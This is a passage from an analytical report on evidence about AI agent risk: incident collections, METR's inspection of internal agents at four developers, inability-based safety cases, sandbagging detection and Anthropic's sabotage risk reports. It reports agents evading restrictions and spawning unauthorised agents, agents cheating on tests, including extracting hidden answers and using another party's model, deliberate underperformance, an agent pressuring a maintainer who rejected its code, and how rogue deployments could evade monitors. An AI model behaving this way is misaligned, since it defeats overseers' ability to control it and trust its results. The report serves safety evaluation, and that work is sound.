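Incidents rose much faster than complaints about AI, so growing discussion can't explain the whole increase. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't conclude that models became more inclined to scheme. Developers released several more autonomous models and tools during those five months, people may have given agents more work, and users may have become better at documenting what went wrong. Dividing 698 by 183,420 doesn't give a rate of misbehaviour either, because the larger number counts suspicious posts and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were.

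An incident appears in the collection only if a user notices it, recognises it as unusual, and is free to post it on X. Confidentiality keeps many professional developers from posting. If an agent successfully hid what it had done, nobody would post about it, so the collection can't show whether agents were generally bad at concealment. Some screenshots may also be fake.

The researchers found no catastrophe, and judged most of the harm to be minor or easy to reverse. Their explanation is that agents mostly worked on code and data, which people can often restore from backups or earlier versions. It has little to do with a lack of skill. Restrictions didn't reliably stop the agents. One that couldn't delete files in the usual way found another way, and another that had permission only to plan reportedly started a second agent that could edit files. In most of these incidents, a more capable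 model with the same access would have had little more to destroy. The second test therefore suggests that the harm was limited by low stakes and by backups, which were often the user's own. The researchers warn that equally frequent misbehaviour will do more damage once people give agents access to more valuable systems.

In some of the worst accidents, limited capability may have caused the harm. Google's coding tool Antigravity misread an instruction to clear a cache and deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs. An agent managing a cryptocurrency fund sent tokens worth about $270,000 in response to a request for four coins. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think poor comprehension could explain such cases better than scheming. If so, a more capable model would have done less harm, contrary to what the limited-capability explanation predicts. Limited capability protects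 only against harms that require skill. The gravest case in the collection, a lawsuit alleging that an OpenAI chatbot validated paranoid beliefs before a murder-suicide, involved only conversation.

The highest-scoring incident, the only one to get 8, looks more strategic. An agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. A third party's safeguard, the project's own review, had kept the code out, although a more persuasive agent might have got the reviewer to give in.

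### METR's inspection of four developers

Posts on X contain almost no information about unreleased models that developers use only internally. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined the risks from internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out as it works. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored the models and about the pace of progress.

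METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what confidential information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report that followed in May.

METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps working on its own without human knowledge or approval, and how well such a group could survive attempts to find it and shut it down. In the notation used earlier, means (the harmful actions agents are able to take) corresponds roughly to $P(C \mid A)$, motive (whether they might attempt such actions) to $P(A)$, and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards) to $P(N \mid A, C)$.

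### Strong engineers, weak strategists

METR assessed agents' means, or capabilities, using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and information from the companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. These projects included finding security flaws and making code run faster. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research organisation Epoch AI, agents recreated complex programs in another programming language without seeing the original code.

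They did much worse when a task called for strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from a careers nonprofit, gives examples of poor judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 was given four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in four runs. In a separate experiment by Andon Labs, an AI running a San Francisco shop ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Its scheduling mistakes also closed the shop for three days.

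METR connects this unevenness to feedback. An agent writing a program can make many small attempts, see which ones work and build on them. An agent trying to stay hidden inside a company can't safely practise this way, because one failed attempt may alert the people it needs to avoid. This helps explain how a model could be excellent at finding security flaws but poor at running a covert operation, which requires keeping several independent records consistent for weeks without a serious mistake.

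In one direct test, Anthropic's best internal models had to distinguish 16 effective plans for subverting the company's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones, and they scored near chance. A test with only 32 items can't rule out a modest ability, but the result is evidence against a strong one. 80,000 Hours adds that recognising a good plan is presumably easier than inventing one.

### Plenty of cheating, no known bids for power

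Agents could overreach simply to finish a task or appear to have finished it. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task when METR made it hard enough. Companies report far lower rates, because cheating becomes this common only when tasks are very difficult or impossible. In another case, the same model was told to use GPT-3.5 through an account that turned out to have no credit left. It noted that only the output would be scored, then went online and used someone else's free AI model instead. An agent short of computing power might start an unauthorised deployment for a similar reason, without any larger ambition.

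METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. METR found 18 in its own capability evaluations, took 24 from public documents and received 2 anonymously from participating companies. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. An AI grader scored how far each agent had knowingly exceeded its task and how hard it had tried to avoid detection.

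Twenty-five of the 44 incidents combined overreach with deception. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if someone had applied it.

This conclusion is partly circular, because an incident would be unlikely to reach the catalogue if the agent had erased the evidence. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases. The sample is also uneven, with 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. That difference may reflect how much each company published, so it is weak evidence of whose models behave worse.

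METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. This is the best evidence for the rival explanation that agents mostly weren't trying. If so, their low motivation was enough to prevent a robust rogue deployment, whatever their skill. Inability would also have been enough, so the outcome was again overdetermined. There would then be little reason to credit inability for the past lack of harm, because no known agent put it to the test, but it would matter more for forecasting, since a new round of training could change what agents attempt.

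### What the monitors contributed

Safeguards are also a plausible reason that serious harm was avoided. METR found that companies' real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, although the systems varied in quality. Monitoring worked partly because the most advanced models had to reason in natural language to solve hard problems, so another system could read their plans. Some safeguards didn't depend on reading the model's reasoning. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to model weights, according to 80,000 Hours.

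A METR researcher playing a rogue model inside Anthropic got past the company's monitors with modest effort, but METR thought current models would find this very hard. This was partly because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read his notes and brainstorming. The models had to do their difficult planning in text that the company could inspect. Their disadvantage therefore came partly from limited skill and partly from planning in text that was monitored. A model that could plan without writing its thoughts down would lose some of that disadvantage even if its judgement didn't improve.

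The researcher also estimated that a deeply misaligned model at Anthropic would be caught within days, or weeks at most. The model would need to take many actions to achieve anything substantial, and each would be another chance for the monitors to detect it. Most of its early sabotage could then be reversed.

### Small rogue deployments, but not robust ones

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. An agent could take roughly the computing power available to its human user, set up further agents and avoid casual notice. It couldn't hide a large deployment from an active investigation, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

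Under the two tests, this case resembles the partial firewall and SARS, at least for lasting deployments. Without safeguards, no one would have investigated, and even a clumsy deployment could have lasted. An AI that was better at strategy might also have kept a deployment going despite the same safeguards. In the 80,000 Hours video, Rob Wiblin argues that until 2026 agents were so unreliable that their motives and opportunities hardly mattered, but that the case for safety now also depends on active countermeasures by the companies. If he is right, the developers' situation went from resembling MERS in Saudi Arabia to resembling SARS. METR made no comparable inspection in 2025, so the timing of that change is uncertain.

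METR's finding also does not rule out serious harm by the agents, since a small deployment might do damage before anyone shut it down. The assessment covered agents inside four companies for one month, so it does not directly estimate the risk from released models or from people who misuse them.

The report was also limited because companies took part voluntarily. A company with embarrassing results could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise details, and METR noted this only where it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, partly to protect its working relationships. These choices are more likely to have made the companies' safeguards look better than worse. If the safeguards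 were weaker than they looked, more of the protection came from the agents' limitations or their lack of motive.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The Decoder reports that in July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so METR may then have stronger evidence to work with than its own evaluations.

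## How can a developer show that a model is unable to do serious harm?

Partly because AI agents had failed certain tests, METR concluded that they lacked the means for a robust rogue deployment. Developers reason the same way when they decide whether a model is safe to release. But a model can also fail a test because the task is faulty, the software around the model is poor, or the model is not trying. A developer who claims that a model is unable to do serious harm has to rule out these explanations and show that the tests cover the ways the model could do harm.

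### The steps of the argument

Clymer and colleagues illustrate their categories of safety argument with a robber and a diamond. The robber won't steal the diamond if he is an infant (inability), if he is in jail (control) or if he is someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness). In their fourth category, deference, the head of a security company vouches that the diamond is safe. An AI developer making this kind of argument would rely on an AI adviser that the developer had already shown to be trustworthy.

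In outline, an inability argument runs as follows:

1. A red team (people who look for ways a system could cause harm) lists the strategies that the model or its users could follow if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks, which are safe to run and which a model should be able to do if it could carry out those strategies.
3. Testers elicit the model's best performance, ideally by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of people doing the tasks.
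4. The model still fails.
5. The developer argues that the model will keep failing for as long as it is in use, even if users modify it or build better software around it.

One strategy that Clymer and colleagues consider is for a model to support itself on the internet, earning money and copying itself. Their proxy task is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. If a model can't do this, it presumably can't run a whole business in secret. Opening an account doesn't necessarily make the model dangerous, but the developer can no longer use this task to argue that it is safe.

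Clymer and colleagues (2024) consider arguments that a model is unable to do serious harm practical and potentially very strong, but expect them to stop working as models improve. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues observed in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) that developers who argued their systems could not cause a catastrophe had so far relied mainly on the systems' lack of capability.

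### A worked example: cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a possible inability argument about hacking. The developer must show that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides this into a claim about conventional attacks and a claim about new kinds of attack that AI might make possible. Nobody can test a model on an attack that nobody has thought of, so the developer promises to watch for new kinds of attack after release and to withdraw the model if necessary. This part of the case relies on a safeguard, even though the template as a whole is about inability.

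For conventional attacks, the developer describes specific combinations of attacker, method and target. One example is someone with technical skills but no security expertise who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer starts with the least demanding attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a test system. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. To decide which scores would be worrying, the developer measures how people at different skill levels do on the same challenges. The claim fails if the model raises the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up.

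Suppose that non-experts with a search engine solve 10% of the challenges and apprentices solve 40%. If non-experts who also have the model solve 25%, the claim still holds, even though the model has helped them a good deal. Many slightly better attackers could still do serious damage, and Goemans and colleagues say future versions should account for the number of attacks as well as their sophistication.

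The developer also has to test the model as an agent working alone, since a skilled attacker could build an agent that hacks better than the attacker can. Finally, the developer has to show that the testers brought out the model's full ability.

The template lists "defeaters", ways a claim could be false despite the evidence for it. A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly. Some attack methods are state secrets, so the developer may not know to test for them. Volunteers in a study may try less hard than criminals would, which would make the human scores a poor guide. A good safety case would respond to each defeater, but the template mostly leaves the responses to the developer.

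### Routes that nobody listed

Balesni and colleagues note that there is no agreed procedure for making sure that a list of dangerous capabilities is complete. Clymer and colleagues set a weaker requirement, which allows the red team to miss some strategies if it is about as good at finding them as hostile users and the model itself. This condition is plausible for a model that plans badly, but much harder to defend for one that plans better than the red team.

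Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 overlooked one way a model could do serious harm. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected that full automation might not be necessary. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enormously and bring the same dangers. Anthropic had tested for a greater ability than the danger required, so a model could fail the test and still be dangerous.

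Anthropic also treated AI research as an early indicator for other sciences, assuming that a model would be able to automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

### Weak elicitation

An agent's performance depends heavily on its scaffolding, the software that gives the model its tools, manages its memory and lets it try again after a mistake. In November 2025, METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max using METR's own scaffolding, but estimated less than an hour using Codex, the scaffolding for OpenAI's coding product. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks weren't identical. Still, a tester who had used only Codex would have put the model's time horizon at less than half of what METR measured with its own scaffolding.

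Faulty tasks can also make a model seem less capable than it is. When METR left out seven tasks that it considered broken or ambiguous, the time horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes.

More computation sometimes improves a model's test results too. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that tests with small compute budgets may miss capabilities that appear only with larger ones, and that the gap may grow as models advance. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents solved more of the hacking challenges in a benchmark called Cybench when they had larger budgets, though the gains were very uneven. But *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly ran out of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on the same benchmark and gained almost nothing from a much larger allowance. METR gave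 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

Testers can check whether they have allowed a model enough computation by raising the budget until its score stops improving. This rules out only one kind of weak elicitation, because the model might still do better with different scaffolding.

Fine-tuning can also fail to reveal a model's full ability. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that can solve physics problems either by deriving the answer or by writing a simulation. If the model is better at simulations but the demonstrations contain only derivations, fine-tuning will teach it to use its weaker method. Goemans and colleagues add that a government may have better training data than the testers, such as a private collection of security flaws. They recommend setting cautious thresholds to allow for this.

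### Sandbagging

Better tools and larger budgets may not help if a model is deliberately performing below its ability. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether experts could recognise this. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes how a red team prepared five versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The team trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three were not trained to underperform. The red team also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

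A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging. Flipping a coin would have got two or three right on average.

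The blue team spent another 80 person-hours on the models, this time with permission to train them, and got two in five right. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. However, it also improved some of the models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

To argue that a model is unable to do serious harm, a developer needs to know what the model can do, but doesn't necessarily need to know whether it was hiding that ability. If training reliably brings out a model's full ability, a model that still fails at a task after training can't do it.

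Training may not work as well outside the experiment. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to recover than those a model hides for its own reasons. Training on tasks other than the sandbagged ones didn't work, so testers need demonstrations of the dangerous task itself or a very similar one. Demonstrations of a project that takes weeks would be expensive to produce. Balesni and colleagues add that in a task with many steps, the model soon reaches situations the demonstrations didn't cover, where it might be able to start sandbagging again.

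Newer work hasn't produced a reliable detector. Psychologists who suspect a patient of faking memory loss use multiple-choice tests, because someone who scores far below chance must know the right answers to avoid them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models. When told to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so their scores didn't fall far below chance. *Propensities Please* (October 2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because testers may not know the model's true ability. It instead looks for a general willingness to sandbag by presenting ordinary data-analysis questions as part of a fictional test for dangerous capabilities.

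METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and thought the model could probably tell when it was being tested. METR searched a sample of the model's reasoning with a monitor that had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, and found no signs of it. METR admitted it had no great way to rule sandbagging out. It was reassured partly because the model seemed too unreliable to mislead testers without leaving evidence.

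This uses one inability argument to support another. Balesni and colleagues warn that the reasoning becomes circular if the test measures the same capabilities that sandbagging requires. METR partly avoided the problem by relying on what it knew about earlier models. But the support weakens over time, because more capable models are better at hitting a chosen score. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to reach a particular accuracy on a general knowledge test. Models better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to sandbag.

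### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer shows where their ability ends. If the longest task takes a person a day and the model completes nearly everything, the model's limit could be tasks that take a person two days or two months. The developer can then no longer point to failures on the test as evidence that the model is unable to do serious harm, although saturation doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

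In 2025, METR estimated how close its tests were to this point. It imagined an agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. This composite agent had a time horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks, so the tests could measure time horizons at least that long. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was still well below that. The model also failed all five attempts at each of two larger software projects, which METR thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours.

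By June 2026, the situation was much less clear. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a newer set of tasks and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

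METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring honest programming. It is more doubtful when arguing that a model is unable to do serious harm, because breaking into the hidden parts of a test takes skill that the developer may be trying to rule out. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but it relied on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI capabilities.

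When tests can no longer show whether a model is capable of serious harm, developers may turn to the opinions of people who use it. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, most of its autonomy tests were already saturated, so it based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools.

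METR found several problems with the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at 1%. Anthropic followed up with the five people who initially gave a higher answer. Afterwards, 15 of the 16 chose "unlikely", while one never answered the question directly. Anthropic didn't follow up in the same way with the employees who had given reassuring answers. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but following up only on the higher answers can still bias the result.

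METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its reasons included its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. The record of public use is useful evidence about Opus 4.6, but a developer can't have such a record when deciding whether to release a model.

### Improvement after release

Even a correct inability argument can become outdated. Users can fine-tune a model or build better scaffolding for it, and a model that learns from its work may pick up new skills. If the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model when this happens. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a different problem, which Clymer and colleagues don't discuss: when a company builds products on someone else's model, the supplier may update the model without notice, leaving the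 company with a model it hasn't assessed.

Developers can allow for improvement with a safety buffer, by setting the threshold for action below the level of capability they consider dangerous. The buffer is the smallest gap they will accept between the model's capability and that dangerous level, while the inability margin is the actual gap. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a buffer that covers a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding, plus extra training that uses over 10% of the original training compute. Once improvements have used up the buffer, the developer has to write a new safety case.

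METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max applied a similar idea to future models by estimating how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months if they improved at the usual pace. METR's worst case was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which allowed for measurement uncertainty and the possibility that OpenAI had equally good models internally 60 days earlier. METR thought most reasonable methods would give less than 20 hours. Even at that level, it expected that agents could not speed up AI research tenfold or survive on their own against efforts to shut them down.

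If time horizons double every $d$ months, the time that a buffer lasts is

$$t = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{T}{h}\right)$$

where $h$ is the current time horizon and $T$ is the level that the developer doesn't want to reach. With a doubling time of four months, going from 2.7 to 20 hours takes about 11.6 months. If the model's true time horizon was at the top of METR's confidence interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, it takes about seven months. An equally capable internal model two months earlier would leave only five.

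The formula describes a developer's successive models, because a single model's time horizon doesn't double every four months after release. It also shows that larger buffers add little time, since doubling the gap between the current level and the threshold gives the developer only four more months.

Measurement uncertainty can matter more than the size of the buffer. Suppose a developer wants to stay below a hypothetical threshold of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The table shows how long the buffer would last starting from each of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

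| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | Time until 160 hours, doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | About 15 months |
| Left out | 71 hours | About 5 months |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Already passed |

METR's 20-hour limit has the same problem. GPT-5.6 Sol was below it if cheating counts as failure, and far above it otherwise.

A buffer also has to last long enough for people to act on it. METR began its official review of Anthropic's February report on 6 March 2026 and published it on 8 May. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 40% in two months. The review covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic already had when METR published the review.

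## How has reliance on inability changed in developers' risk reports since 2025?

Anthropic has assessed much the same danger in a series of models since October 2025, so its risk reports show how one developer's reasoning changed as its models improved. Anthropic at first called this danger sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a model acting on its own does something that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, the model might fake the results of safety research or copy its own weights to an outside server. The reports leave out harm that people deliberately cause with a model.

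A model is misaligned if it has goals or habits its developers don't want, and an alignment assessment is a set of tests for them.

| Date | Model | Claims about inability | Other claims | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Unreliable when working alone for more than tens of minutes; can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks | Unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Very low, but not completely negligible |
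| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the assessment; too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm despite the safeguards | Training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals; the assessment found none | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Can't reliably carry out complex tasks in secret | Probably wouldn't attempt serious harm; monitoring would probably catch most attempts | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
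| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | Unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Dangerous hidden goals are unlikely; Anthropic would probably limit the harm in time; its list of routes to harm is sufficient | Low |

These ratings show the direction of change better than its size. They are rough, and in 2025 Anthropic's researchers said they understood the routes to harm too poorly to agree on a probability. The reports' scope has also changed. The April report, for example, left out use by outside customers because few had access to Mythos Preview.

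### Opus 4: too unreliable for a long plan

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice. Anthropic expected its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on managing catastrophic risk, to require such reports for more capable models.

Most of the evidence that Opus 4 was unreliable is mundane. Anthropic (2025) mentions that the model repeatedly made errors in two- and three-digit arithmetic, called software functions that didn't exist, and tried to receive payments at made-up account numbers. A model that makes such mistakes would probably also fail visibly at a sabotage plan with many steps. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4's limits made its "relatively simple safeguards and alignment assessments effective".

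Unreliability offered less protection against single actions that don't need a long plan. Anthropic was least able to rule out a deliberate leak of its own confidential information, although this route was also the furthest from a direct catastrophe.

METR checked the report with access to the unredacted text and to Anthropic employees. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low. It thought Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with very expensive scaffolding, but considered even that far below the ability needed for sabotage. The gap was wide enough that an error in measuring the model's reliability wouldn't have changed the conclusion.

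### Opus 4.6: a limit that was harder to demonstrate

By February 2026 Anthropic no longer claimed that its best model was unreliable after tens of minutes. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* describes Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. Anthropic still claimed that the model couldn't do ambitious harm, but now explicitly assumed that the company's security and monitoring were in place. Its argument had moved partly from what Clymer and colleagues call "inability" to what they call "control".

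Anthropic also changed what would trigger a report. It had promised to write one for every model more capable than Opus 4.5 without first determining whether the model had crossed the threshold, so that following its policy wouldn't depend on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities".

The evidence of restraint was mixed. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants when instructed in certain tests to pursue one narrow objective single-mindedly.

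Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a companion document that covers the whole company, listed sabotage as one of four dangers. Two of the others concerned chemical and biological weapons. For new kinds of these weapons, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was not yet capable enough to help well-resourced groups, and the only mitigation it listed was to keep monitoring the model's capabilities. For known weapons, Anthropic could no longer rely on inability, because Opus 4.6 had extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry. It relied instead on safeguards, including real-time conversation filters, vetting of users who are exempt from the filters, and measures against theft of the weights.

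Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons very low but not negligible, and the risk from new ones low with substantial uncertainty. So a developer that can no longer argue that its model is incapable of causing harm can still rate the risk as low, if its safeguards are good enough to justify that rating instead.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), based on a version from 3 March, again accepted the overall conclusion but found more to criticise. METR agreed that, with safeguards in place, Opus 4.6's limits made ambitious harm very difficult. It was "uncertain" whether the model could hide dangerous goals from the assessment, because the evidence taken together was not convincing.

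METR had two main objections. It thought Opus 4.6 might have recognised the artificial tests, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed, so there could be more. It also found very little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic had relied mainly on a small survey of employees, had made few predictions that a test could prove wrong, and hadn't trained the model specifically to bring out its best performance at concealment.

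Such evidence can be unreliable, as one exchange between the two organisations shows. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected flaws.

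METR accepted the conclusion partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. METR said it would have been less confident without that record.

### Mythos Preview: perhaps able, but not in secret

In April, Anthropic gave up most of what remained of its claim that its best model couldn't do the tasks needed to cause harm. It wrote that Mythos Preview "may be capable of performing all the tasks required" for every route to harm in the report, if it had enough computation, no monitoring, and the chance to fail and try again. The model also had the opportunity to perform most of the actions involved, so a lack of access couldn't rule out any of the routes either.

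In the notation used earlier, Anthropic was no longer willing to assume that $P(C \mid A)$, the chance that an attempt would work if nobody interfered, was low. It still argued that Mythos Preview was too unreliable to succeed without practice and too poor at concealment to get past the safeguards, which is mostly a claim about $P(N \mid A, C)$.

A few of the older arguments survived. Anthropic thought that keeping a copy of Mythos Preview running undetected outside the company would be near or beyond the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic also knew of weaknesses in its monitors, but didn't expect the model to exploit them, because the model had no information about them and no feedback to learn from. This protection depends on what the model doesn't know, so it could disappear even if the model became no more skilled.

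The evidence on concealment was reassuring, but less so than before. In one test of covert capability, the success rate in runs with long written reasoning rose from about 0% to about 3.8%. On two other tests, Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6. Tests of whether it could pick good moments to act gave inconsistent results. Anthropic called these results "moderately strong evidence" that the model couldn't reliably perform complex covert tasks, but acknowledged that its tests didn't closely match the actions it was worried about.

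Anthropic thought sandbagging was unlikely but couldn't rule it out. In one run of a different test, the model had several suspiciously good solutions to choose from and submitted a worse one to avoid attracting attention.

Anthropic may also have accidentally made it easier for the model to conceal things. Because of a technical error, the software that graded the model during training had access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of episodes. A model rewarded partly for its written reasoning may learn to leave out anything that looks bad. Anthropic doesn't know whether this happened. The same error had affected Opus 4.6, so it is also relevant to the evidence in the February report.

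### Why silence counts as evidence

Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos Preview found reckless attempts to get around obstacles, but no sign of dangerous hidden goals. The company considers three possible explanations:

1. The model has no such goals.
2. It has them and hid them.
3. It has them, but nothing in the assessment brought them out.

Anthropic considers concealment unlikely because Mythos Preview appears unable to keep secrets, or to reason without leaving traces, consistently enough to avoid detection in every kind of situation. It thinks the third explanation is less likely than the first because the assessment included real work inside the company, which probably gave the model opportunities to cause harm. It therefore concludes, with moderate confidence, that the model has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk.

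So the case for the model's restraint depends on its inability to conceal. A short calculation shows how much. Let $m$ be the probability, before any testing, that a model has dangerous goals, and let $q$ be the chance that such a model would get through the assessment without showing them. Assume that a model without dangerous goals always passes. If the assessment finds nothing, the probability that the model has dangerous goals after all is

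$$P(\text{goals} \mid \text{no sign}) = \frac{mq}{mq + (1-m)}$$

Suppose that $m$, the probability of dangerous goals before the assessment, is 10%. If a misaligned model would pass the assessment only 2% of the time, a clean result lowers that probability to about 0.2%. If it would pass half the time, the probability is still about 5%. If it could always hide its goals, the probability stays at 10% and the assessment provides no evidence. These numbers are invented, but for any $m$ between 0 and 1, a clean result is weaker evidence against dangerous goals when the model is better at hiding them.

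Better concealment also helps a model get past monitoring after the assessment. Suppose monitoring misses 5% of harmful actions by the model that hides poorly and 50% by the one that hides well. The chance that a model has dangerous goals and that monitoring misses a given harmful action then rises from about 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 38.

The tests of covert capability support Anthropic's estimates of both the chance that the model attempts serious harm and the chance that it succeeds. If Anthropic has underestimated the model's covert capability, both chances are higher than it thinks, so multiplying them as if they were independent would understate the risk.

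Even the evidence from older models depends on their limited ability to hide dangerous goals. Anthropic thinks its training process is unlikely to produce such goals partly because earlier models showed none in wide use. This is evidence only if those models would have revealed such goals, and Anthropic argues that they were too weak at concealment to avoid doing so. The argument is more convincing for the older models because they were weaker, but it provides less evidence about a very different successor. Anthropic gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview because that model was a larger jump than previous releases.

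### The critics and Anthropic's answers

METR had identified a gap in this reasoning in October 2025. Anthropic's evidence concerned hiding complex tasks, such as secretly sabotaging an experiment, but keeping a goal out of written reasoning might be much simpler. METR thought that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't reveal, especially since its training had probably discouraged it from writing down harmful thoughts.

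METR still considered this unlikely and didn't think it created a significant risk, partly because Opus 4 was limited in other ways. A model that hides its intentions can't do much to act on them if it fails at any long task. This argument was much weaker by April 2026, when Anthropic accepted that Mythos Preview might be able to perform every task on its list.

thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, takes an intermediate position. A model would have to be a lot smarter to disguise a severe problem on purpose across so many different tests. But there are fairly simple strategies that would get a misaligned model through all of them, if it happened to settle on one during training and nobody noticed. In thezvi's view, Anthropic's own exercise with a deliberately misaligned model confirms this.

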